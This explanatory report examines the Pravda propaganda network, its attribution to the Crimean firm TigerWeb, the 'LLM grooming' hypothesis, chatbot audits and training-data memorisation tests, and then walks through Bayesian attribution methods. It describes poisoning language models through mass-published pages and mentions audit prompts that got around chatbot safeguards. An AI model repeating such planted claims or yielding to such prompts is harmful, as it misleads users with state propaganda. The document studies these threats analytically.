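VIGINUM, the French agency that detects foreign digital interference, began in 2023 with one site, pravda-fr.com, and looked for others like it. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report in two parts, describes 193 sites in three groups:

- five "pravda" sites for Western countries, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, which began publishing in mid-2023;
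- 41 sites named after towns, nearly all in Ukraine, which someone registered in waves between April and December 2022;
- 147 local news sites for Russian and Ukrainian places, the oldest from 2013.

Four of the five pravda domains were registered on 24 June 2023. All five sites shared one IP address on a server in Russia and had the same page code, layout and outgoing links. The Ukrainian group's servers had neighbouring addresses, so VIGINUM looked for the pravda server in the same range. It sent a request for pravda-fr.com to all 255 addresses and noted which one returned the site. The two groups also used the same favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title.

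None of these signs is strong evidence alone, because anyone can copy an icon and the hosting company, Reg.ru, rents servers to many unrelated customers. VIGINUM considered the signs together and concluded with high confidence that the two groups belonged to the same infrastructure. It was more cautious about the 147 older sites, whose shared layout and links suggested a common administrator.

The older sites contained evidence linking them to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol. Archived copies from 2016 onwards had TigerWeb's logo at the foot of the page, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies showed a Gmail address that VIGINUM traced to TigerWeb's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's website also had a page about lugansk-news.ru, one of the Ukrainian-town sites, although its list of past projects included no news portals. The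 registration dates are consistent with a single operator registering domains in bulk. On 2 December 2013, 25 of the domains were registered at intervals of less than three minutes, and 30 more were registered within minutes of each other on 29 November 2018.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, and the Finnish company CheckFirst checked this work. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide*, published in February 2025, reports the same logo on archived pages of crimea-news.com and sochi-news.com. It also reports that TigerWeb's website shared a Google AdSense code with 14 of the news sites. The shared code is harder to explain away than the logo because it identifies the account Google pays for advertisements on a page, so a copycat would have no reason to keep someone else's.

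The logo, the Gmail address and the advertising code come from the older sites. The connection to the five Western sites depends on shared servers and software. DFRLab strengthened that connection by showing that the older and newer sites fetch their articles through an identical internal interface, with the same address format and settings. Another operator could in principle have bought that software from TigerWeb, but would also have had to rent the neighbouring servers and copy the icon. VIGINUM says the company began in 2015, while DFRLab found TigerWeb working as an agency in 2013 and formally registered in 2019.

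### Links to the Russian state

Shevchenko was a project manager in 2015 and 2016 at Krymtechnologii. The company answered to the information ministry of Crimea's Russian-backed government and built a website celebrating Russia's annexation of the peninsula. In 2020 he came second in the regional round of a web developers' competition, and the minister handed out the prizes. DFRLab also reports that Russia's telecoms regulator has approved crimea-news.com's social media pages, and that TigerWeb built a website for a property valuation business that Russian occupation authorities in Ukraine later appointed. A web developer in Simferopol could have all of these connections without taking orders from anyone.

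VIGINUM also compared the network with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States says is run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Both networks registered many sites up to late 2013, very few for the next five years, and many again from around the end of 2018. But VIGINUM says TigerWeb may instead have paused because Shevchenko had taken the job at Krymtechnologii and was then setting up his company. The pravda sites drew on a Telegram channel run by a writer for a site linked to Inforos. On X, 304 automated accounts from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, shared six links to pravda articles.

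VIGINUM said it could not formally confirm a direct link between TigerWeb's network and Inforos. It hypothesized that TigerWeb was a service provider for an operator VIGINUM had not identified.

DFRLab found one possible piece of evidence of a client. On a Russian site that rates web agencies, a review in the name of crimea-news.com says, "I ordered the creation of a news aggregator of Crimea." However, Shevchenko had written on his own blog as early as 2011 about creating a Crimean news aggregator, so he may have written the review himself to advertise his firm.

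The investigation therefore identified a company and a named person, but did not establish whether anyone directed them. Later accounts are less careful. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that tracks misinformation, places the network in Moscow in its title. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network* (2024), an entry in a database of incidents, lists the threat actor simply as "Russia". VIGINUM could make its official finding of "foreign digital interference" without identifying a state client, because the finding relied on the methods, the apparent purpose and the involvement of at least one Russian actor.

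### Do the sites target machines or people?

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, introduced the term "LLM grooming" in its February 2025 report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*. The report bases its argument on three observations: the network publishes an enormous amount, its sites are unpleasant for people to use, and hardly anyone visits them.

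The project estimated the output by counting articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, then multiplying the average of 213 by the 97 sites in the network. This gives the figure of 3.6 million articles a year that Danet cites. The estimate is rough because more than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample came from a single Serbian-language site. Without that site, the same calculation gives about two million a year. The project thinks the true figure is higher than 3.6 million, because its sample missed some of the busiest sites, such as the US site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

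NewsGuard presents the 3.6 million articles as the total for 2024, but the sample dates from January and February 2025. According to Pulse-Z, a news website, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, put the output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. At 6,000 a day, the total for 2024 would be about 2.2 million.

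The sites have no search function, their home pages often stop scrolling, and pictures overlap the text. Machine translation produces errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies, on the site for Taiwan. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and the working X accounts followed one another. The operators seemed to do little to attract or keep human readers, so the project judged that the most likely audience was search engine crawlers and the programs that collect training data.

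A site optimised for search engine crawlers may still be meant for the people who read the search results. VIGINUM had already found that the sites were built to rank well. The French site did not appear among the first Google results for "France Ukraine", but it came top for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow query with less competition. TigerWeb sells search optimisation as one of its main services. The American Sunlight Project counts the optimisation as further evidence of grooming, but a firm that only wanted human visitors would also have optimised its sites.

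The low traffic does not show whether the network was aimed at people or only at machines, because a failed attempt to reach people would also draw few visitors. Some sites had more traffic than the US one. According to VIGINUM, the five pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

The timing is also weak evidence. The project points out that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But TigerWeb had been making news portals since 2013, and the 41 sites for Ukrainian-area towns used the same automatic copying, so most of the registrations VIGINUM found came before ChatGPT. The expansion into languages such as Welsh and Māori came later and could reflect a new interest in AI, though adding a language takes little effort when software does the translating.

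Evading sanctions is another plausible purpose. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, and VIGINUM described the network as an alternative channel for their messages. DFRLab found that the network's five largest sources in March 2026 were RT and four other Russian news outlets, several of them under EU restrictions. A copy on an unfamiliar domain, without the original logo, can reach readers whom RT's own site cannot.

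The operators may also benefit from volume itself. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. If a client pays TigerWeb by the article or the country, the company would profit from a Basque site even if nobody read it.

The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Russia. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quotes this as foreshadowing the Pravda network's effects. Dougan is known for a separate network of fake local news sites, so his remark shows that a propagandist in Moscow had the idea, but it is weak evidence of Shevchenko's intentions.

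The American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been" built to flood language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this purpose almost certain. Its new evidence is that the English site has a robots.txt file (which tells crawlers where they may go) and a sitemap listing its pages. Both files make its articles easy to collect, but ordinary publishers use them too, to appear in search results. Flooding language models is a plausible purpose, and it is compatible with the others, but the published evidence does not justify near certainty.

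### Does the network change what chatbots say?

The best-known figure comes from a NewsGuard audit, which reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, repeated false claims spread by the network in 33.55% of answers. They rejected the claims in 48.22% and gave no clear answer in 18.22%. NewsGuard tested 15 claims and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

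Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known claims such as NATO troops fighting in Ukraine, and five imitated obscure claims that only Pravda stories made.

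| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in neutral, leading and malicious wording | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caution | Confirming it |
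| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" There was no ban, because Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine, but the wording could lead a chatbot to explain one. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, which makes it easy to answer "no". NewsGuard published no separate rate for its neutral questions, so its 33.55% figure does not show how often a person asking in good faith would have received a false answer.

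The scoring also widened the gap, since NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated a claim even if it also warned the reader to be careful. The chatbots in the second study may also have done better because it ran later, when a search could find NewsGuard's account of why several of the claims were false. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, which makes these explanations for the gap hard to test.

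NewsGuard's earlier work gives another reason to doubt that the Pravda network is responsible for the whole 33.55%. Sadeghi (2024) reported in June 2024 that leading chatbots repeated claims from Dougan's fake local news sites in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard found almost the same rate for two different networks, so the rate may depend more on how NewsGuard questions chatbots than on the network it is studying.

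The two studies' results are closer on links. NewsGuard counted 56 answers that linked to false stories on the network's sites, and Alyukov and colleagues counted 34 that linked to the network at all. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 and Grok-2 gave the other six. Only four of these answers used the links to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation. About ten presented the Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

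Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 false answers and never linked to the network. It may have relied on another source or guessed, since the question already contained the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that invention explains their own results, because they saw no made-up web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes. Neither team controlled what the chatbots retrieved, so neither could settle this by removing the suspect page and asking again, as was done in the Orrin case.

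### Gaps in the available information

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. All 34 links appeared in answers to the NewsGuard questions or the obscure ones, and none in the 96 answers to the three questions on well-known claims. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda pages in answers to many kinds of question, and conclude that chatbots cite the network when they can find nothing better.

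This test cannot separate the two explanations as cleanly as suggested. A search tool picks the pages that best fit the question. A planted page competes with thousands of respectable ones on a famous subject but may have no competition on an obscure one, so deliberate flooding would also show its effects mainly on obscure subjects. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an ISD investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps, known as data voids, on purpose.

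Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could exploit gaps in coverage, but argue that its operator would then concentrate on obscure topics. The Pravda sites instead copy everything from their sources, whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but it doesn't rule out an operator who publishes everything and benefits whenever a gap happens to appear. A data void explains why a chatbot chose a Pravda page, but the chatbot could choose it only because the network had published it.

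Later tests suggest a small effect. ISD reported in November 2025 that popular models rarely cited the network in its study. The same month, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal check that put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims in them false and linked to fact-checkers. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both of the larger audits, so neither the 33.55% nor the 5% figure describes the chatbots of late 2026.

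### Traces in the training data

A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a Pravda page by blocking the domain, but it cannot easily remove what a model learned in training. In a 2026 study, DFRLab found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Comparing that number with the 250 documents that were enough to poison models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues is misleading, even though it is 160 times larger, because those documents all taught one response to one trigger, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects in ordinary prose. The articles are also a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, which developers filter and deduplicate before training. The count of 37 also undermines NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated" in the outputs of Western AI systems,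 at least if they got there through training on this archive.

To find out whether a model had memorised an article, DFRLab gave it the opening sentence and checked whether it wrote the rest. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the chat training that hides such memories. Unfortunately, the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test Pravda material properly. It tested other propaganda instead:

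- The model completed a January 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelgänger campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms. Those pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive had saved empty pages.
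- It did reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, a type of page on the Glassbridge sites that loads without JavaScript.

The Doppelgänger result suggests that the number of archived pages does not reliably predict an effect. DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda articles to skew future models "almost certainly", and more so in languages with less training data. DFRLab's test also measures whether a model has memorized an article, not whether it accepts the article's claims. A model that can recite an RT article from its first sentence may still call the claim false when asked about it.

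### Reaching models through other sites

Pravda material can also reach a model through pages that no blocklist would catch. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Researchers read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites. They judged that 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, 11% mentioned its Russian origin without explaining the operation, and 3% described the operation properly. In the other 5%, the link was somewhere peripheral, such as the comments. Three-quarters of the sites mainly published commentary, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* were among those that linked to the network as a credible source.

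The American Sunlight Project had suggested this as another purpose of mass publication, since people tend to believe claims they see repeatedly in different sources. ISD adds that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust, even when the linking page disputes the article. ISD did not test whether these links changed any chatbot's answers.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents the same pattern in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. VIGINUM had found an early example from December 2023, when a user called Lataupefr added two pravda-fr.com articles as sources to a French Wikipedia page on the naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the page was created. The account name is weak evidence of motive, because a contributor who found the site through Google would leave the same record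 as one working for the network.

### The EU sanctions

On 15 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) added nine people and six organisations to the EU's sanctions list for Russia's destabilising activities. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said TigerWeb had spread pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, including France. Listing freezes any assets that those listed hold in the EU and forbids EU citizens and companies to provide them with funds, according to Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation*.

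Neither measure takes a website offline. TigerWeb is based in Simferopol, and VIGINUM had found its servers in Russia, so it may have few European assets to freeze. Euromaidan Press' *EU renews sanctions targeting Russia's shadow war against European democracy* reports that the Council extended the listings to October 2026, so they were in force when DFRLab checked on the network that spring.

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, published in April 2026, found more than 150 sites still publishing in over 80 languages. On 3 February, twenty of them carried a story that Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never happened.

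Blocking the sites would be more direct, but DFRLab explains that EU member states manage blocking themselves and do so unevenly. Blocks are also easy to evade. Several European internet providers block RT's main domain, but a copy that RT registered in March 2022 remains available throughout the EU. The American Sunlight Project found that the Pravda operators also changed or redirected their domains each time researchers exposed new ones.

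Shutting down TigerWeb would not affect the people who wrote the false claims. The story about De Wever, for example, began on the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, and the Pravda sites copied it from there.

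## How sure can an attribution be?

VIGINUM had high confidence that two groups of Pravda sites belonged to one infrastructure, and DFRLab thought it almost certain that the network existed to flood language models. A reader can compare these judgements only if both organisations use these terms in the same way. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) found that the public standards for such judgements were inconsistent.

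The most developed attempt at a common standard is the Information Influence Attribution Framework. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) proposed it for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and the Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats. Microsoft adapted it for its own analysts, and *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) revised it. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the NATO centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, then applied it to real campaigns.

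### Sorting the evidence

Analysts who use the framework sort evidence into three categories. Technical evidence consists of traces such as domain records, server addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for example whether dozens of accounts post the same text within minutes. Contextual evidence concerns the content and timing of the material, its intended audience and who stands to gain. Evidence in each category can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data or classified intelligence.

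| | Open sources | Proprietary data | Classified intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain ownership, server addresses, business ties | Account and login records | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Patterns of posting, sharing and following | Fuller records of the same activity | Intercepted signals, informants |
| Contextual | Narratives, language, political setting, likely beneficiaries | Links to accounts that a platform removed earlier | Secret political assessments |

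Most public attributions use only the first two columns. Analysts also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether they may collect the evidence and whether they should publish their conclusion.

Smith and colleagues conclude that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two categories, a stated range of confidence and a list of missing evidence. They value financial records most, because money is harder to hide than content, but investigators usually need legal powers to see these records.

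Technical evidence varies in strength. After the EU banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at ISD looked for substitute domains. They counted a domain as part of RT's network only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as a tracking code that sent its visitor statistics to the same Google Analytics account as a known RT site. That code is strong evidence because an outsider has no reason to send RT those statistics.

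The evidence is much weaker for fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The site has a private registrant, a popular Russian registrar, a server shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates from Let's Encrypt. Smith and colleagues admit that harmless sites often have these features, but argue that the combination raises confidence. That is true only if the combination is more common among influence operations than among other sites, and they give no figures for this. An ordinary small business in Russia could have a site with all four. The link to Prigozhin comes from the public record of who founded the organisation.

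Behavioural evidence has a similar weakness. Analysts classify it with DISARM, a catalogue of about 390 manipulation techniques, which helps them compare campaigns. But anyone can use many of these techniques, such as putting a broadcaster's logo on a fake video.

### Degrees of state involvement

Investigators who have identified an operator still have to work out what role, if any, a state played. Smith and colleagues use a ten-stage scale that Healey designed for cyberattacks. Its two lowest stages cover states that try to stop attacks from their territory but may lack the laws or skills to do so. Smith and colleagues question how well these stages fit influence operations, since a democracy may be unable to prevent misleading speech without restricting free expression. The table shows the other eight stages.

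| Stage | The state's part | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | It knows about the operation and does nothing | The operation serves its interests |
| Encouraged | Outsiders run the operation and officials encourage it | Officials repeat its claims |
| Shaped | Outsiders run it with some state support | Informal contact with officials; claims that change when the state's do |
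| Coordinated | It coordinates and assists outsiders, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| Ordered | It directs proxies to run the operation | Proof of command |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without their government's approval | Proof that nobody authorised it |
| Executed or integrated | Government staff and resources run it | Direct control, official involvement |

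Smith and colleagues applied the whole framework to a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts at the Ukrainian centre, working with the company Osavul, collected more than 130,000 messages on the subject from July to December 2023. They identified 86 incidents, each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme.

The technical evidence was mostly about timing. In a sample of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same text within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a single channel, Politika Strany, and the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian news outlets. The behavioural evidence included 19 comments under posts by major Ukrainian media, in which 11 accounts accused Zelensky and the United States of profiting from military aid. The comments matched templates that a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia distributes with posting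 instructions. The contextual evidence was that the stories echoed Russian state media and became more frequent after Zelensky visited the United States in December.

Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence moderate to high, and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. They concluded with high confidence (80% or more) that Russia's role lay between shaping the campaign and coordinating it. They had no payment records or contracts, and acknowledged that some people spread the stories unwittingly.

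This is good evidence that somebody organised the campaign, but weaker evidence of the state's role. The analysts classified incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the stories matched Kremlin propaganda, so the resemblance to Russian state messaging came partly from how they selected the incidents. "Coordinated" is also a doubtful upper limit, because the analysts lacked evidence about contracts and direct assistance. They point to the campaign's bots and other resources, but a wealthy sympathiser could have paid for those.

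All the cases in the report are campaigns that its authors already believed were Russian. The exercise therefore shows how to use the framework, but not how often it would clear an innocent suspect. To find out whether judgements made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, researchers would need a set of operations whose culprits they knew.

### What "high confidence" means

The 80% figure also conflicts with the scale that Smith and colleagues present. On that scale, 40% to 59% is moderate confidence, 60% to 79% is high, and 80% or more is very high, so the corruption case should have received the top label. They attribute the same bands to Microsoft, but Microsoft's 2023 definitions have three levels and no percentages. Under those definitions, a high-confidence judgement generally relies on high-quality information but can still be wrong.

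Probability and confidence are different, so a single scale can't express both. Someone who has examined a coin can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%. Similarly, an investigator with excellent records can be confident that two employees of the same firm are equally likely to have posted a text.

Likelihoods expressed in words cause more confusion than those expressed in numbers. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) describes an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". He meant a 30% chance, but a colleague who had helped him write the article took it to mean 80%. Heuer recommends putting a number or a range in brackets after such phrases. Smith and colleagues want every major claim to carry a confidence range, the categories of evidence behind it and a short explanation of the gaps.

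### How uncertainty compounds

An attribution combines several judgements, and an error in any of them can lead to the wrong person. Suppose the investigators in the Orrin case are 95% sure that the hidden line in the trade directory caused the recommendation. The table gives invented figures for that judgement and the three that follow it.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps are right | Probability that every step so far is right |
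|---|---|---|
| The hidden line caused the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Investigators found the account that posted it | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The marketing agency controlled the account | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| The suspected client directed the agency | 0.60 | 0.41 |

On the scale that Smith and colleagues use, the first three judgements have very high confidence and the last has high confidence, but the complete account is only moderately likely. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* explains that people tend to average the figures instead of multiplying them. The average here is 0.81, about twice the correct answer of 0.41. A chain can't be more probable than its least probable step, so further proof that the hidden line caused the answer would hardly help. Raising the first figure from 0.95 to 1 would raise the total only to 0.43.

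The result is the probability that every step of this account is right. The client could still be responsible if some details are wrong, for example if it hired a different agency. Investigators who only want to know whether the client was responsible would have to add the probabilities of those other routes.

### Comparing suspects

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a judgement. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes research in which CIA analysts used it to compare two explanations:

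R = P × L

P is the odds in favour of one explanation over the other before the new evidence. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true than if the other were. R is the revised odds. Zlotnick's analysts estimated only L for each item of evidence, and a computer calculated R.

Suppose someone plants web pages claiming that a Baltic ferry company hides its accidents, and AI assistants repeat the claim. The suspects are a contractor for a hostile state, a marketer for a rival company, and a prankster. Investigators then find that the pages share a server with sites from one of the contractor's earlier campaigns.

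| Suspect | Probability before | Probability of shared hosting if guilty | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State contractor | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 68% |
| Marketer | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 28% |
| Prankster | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the sum of the products, 0.176. In Zlotnick's terms, the odds of the contractor being guilty rather than the marketer started at 2 to 5. The shared hosting is six times as likely if the contractor is guilty as if the marketer is, so the odds become 12 to 5.

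The pages also contain a slogan from the contractor's earlier campaign. Newspapers had printed the slogan, so anyone could have copied it. If it is equally likely to appear no matter who is guilty, every product shrinks by the same factor and the percentages stay at 68, 28 and 3.

The starting figures matter as much as the evidence. The US National Academies describe a method that tallies the evidence consistent with each hypothesis, and note the objection that it ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. If the investigators had started with 5% for the contractor, 60% for the marketer and 35% for the prankster, the shared hosting would have left the marketer the leading suspect at 62%, with the contractor at 31%. Low starting figures for states are often reasonable, since Google's scan suggested that individual site authors had written most of the injected text it found.

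Heuer illustrates the mistake of ignoring base rates with the example of a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot is right 80% of the time, but 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. In 100 encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. The probability that the jet is Cambodian is therefore only 12 in 29, or 41%.

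### False flags

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make the attack look like someone else's work. Microsoft reports that countries have created campaigns and online personas that appear to share another country's background and motives. It adds that several countries often have the same priorities, so asking who benefits is less useful.

The slogan on the ferry pages could be a false flag, and it would mislead investigators if they gave it too much weight. If they judged it five times as likely to come from the contractor as from the marketer or the prankster, their estimate of the probability that the contractor was responsible would rise from 68% to 91%.

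Investigators can guard against this by adding the imitator to the list of suspects. Suppose they give a rival state that is imitating the contractor a starting probability of 5% and reduce the marketer's to 45%. If the imitator is as likely as the contractor to use that server, the shared hosting leaves the contractor at 60% and raises the imitator to 15%. The contractor is still four times as likely as the imitator, because the hosting evidence fits both equally well. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence that an imitator could not easily produce, such as a payment from the contractor's bank account.

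The textbook *Intelligence Analysis* recommends distinguishing an event from a report that it happened. Similarly, a Russian comment in a page's code shows that someone put Russian text there, but not that the author was Russian.

False flags also work better when they fit what investigators expect. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles because he thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish. An analyst who already suspects the contractor may likewise accept a copied slogan too easily. In the conference talk *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, Palmertz (2025) warned that this bias is especially strong when analysts expect foreign interference.

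### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the ferry investigators also notice that the pages and the contractor's earlier sites have the same hosting company. If they treat this as independent evidence with the same likelihoods as the shared server, the contractor's probability rises to 93%. But sites on the same server normally have the same hosting company, so the probability should stay at 68%.

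Smith and colleagues mistakenly count the same evidence twice in their summary of fondfbr.ru, listing its Let's Encrypt certificates in two separate rows, both times as a sign that the owner wanted anonymity. Several organisations can also appear to confirm an attribution when they all rely on the same original investigation. An investigator who uses someone else's conclusion therefore has to find out what evidence it came from.

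### Naming the footprint instead of the actor

The ferry example assumed that a marketer would rarely share a server with a state contractor. A case in the EEAS's annual report on foreign manipulation (2026) makes such assumptions risky. A network of fake accounts on X boosted posts from both the Russia-aligned Operation Overload and the China-aligned Spamouflage, and the EEAS thinks the network was for hire. If the ferry pages' server also accepted any paying customer, the probability that a marketer's pages would share it with a state contractor might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The marketer would then be the leading suspect, with a probability of 61%.

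The EEAS and VIGINUM deal with this uncertainty by separating an operation's digital footprint from the people behind it. They call the footprint an Information Manipulation Set, which consists of the behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that investigators presume come from one threat actor, who may be unknown. Doppelgänger has named operators, the Russian firms Social Design Agency and Struktura. Storm-1516 created 453 websites in five networks during 2025, and the EEAS calls it Russia-aligned but does not attribute it. The EEAS also calls the Pravda network Russia-aligned, although the EU has sanctioned TigerWeb.

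A footprint lets analysts connect incidents and warn platforms about it before they know who is responsible. Palmertz calls the failure to make such connections "linkage blindness". The opposite risk is that analysts will combine two customers of the same contractor into one footprint, because the definition of a footprint presumes a single actor.

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left the remaining 65% unattributed. It says the unattributed incidents showed signs of coordination with networks it had already linked to Russia or China.

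These figures do not measure the two countries' share of the world's manipulation. The EEAS describes its sample as selective, and 88% of the content it recorded came from X, partly because X's data were easier to obtain. The EEAS also mapped about 3,000 of the most active channels and connected those that had appeared in the same incident. These connections do not necessarily show coordination, since a blogger who reposts Russian material out of conviction could have the same ones as a blogger who follows orders. About nine-tenths of the channels on the map are only "state-aligned", meaning the EEAS could not directly link them to a state.

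### The costs of accusing and of staying silent

Whether 68% is high enough depends on what the investigators plan to do. If W is the harm that a wrong accusation would cause and S is the harm of staying silent about a real culprit, then accusing causes less expected harm when the probability of guilt is greater than

W / (W + S)

If wrongly accusing the contractor in public would do four times as much harm as staying silent when it is responsible, the threshold for an accusation is 80%, and the ferry investigators should not name it. Wrongly warning AI companies in private about the contractor's other sites might do only a quarter as much harm as staying silent when the warning is right. The threshold for a warning would then be 20%, so the investigators should send it.

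A wrong accusation can lead to sanctions on innocent people, and it rewards whoever staged a false flag. It can also discredit honest speech. Many Ukrainians worry about corruption for good reasons, and a government could use a careless attribution to dismiss them as Russian agents. SAUFEX (2026), a research consortium, therefore argues that attribution requires high confidence. Investigators also face lawsuits, and Smith and colleagues expect more of them from organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus.

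Staying silent about an operation lets it continue and leaves other targets unprepared. The EEAS warns that hostile acts without consequences may become normal. According to Palmertz, attribution can also force attackers to replace their tools. But some attackers may take exposure as proof that their operation is working and spend more on it. The Pravda sites were still publishing months after the EU sanctioned their operator, so public blame may achieve less than its supporters hope.

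Politicians weigh these consequences differently from analysts. Smith and colleagues note that leaders sometimes avoid an attribution despite strong evidence and sometimes make one on weaker evidence. Hedling and Ördén argue in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* (2025) that researchers have borrowed their approach from cyber deterrence and overlooked the politics behind these decisions.

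Investigators can also publish only the part of an attribution that they trust. Smith and colleagues distinguish between attributing an operation to the territory it came from, to people associated with an organisation, to an organisation acting for a state, and to the individuals who did the work. In the Orrin case, the investigators could name the agency with a probability of 68% and say that they had not established who directed it. A court or a sanctions body would apply its own standard of proof to each claim.

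### Publishing the evidence

Social media platforms typically name a culprit when they remove a network of fake accounts but rarely share their evidence, according to Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*. Outsiders then cannot find mistakes. Readers can spot the duplicated certificate evidence for fondfbr.ru only because Smith and colleagues published their table. The Russian security company Kaspersky writes on its research blog, Securelist, that one state's attribution can have serious consequences for others, such as the owners of infrastructure, who therefore want access to the technical evidence.

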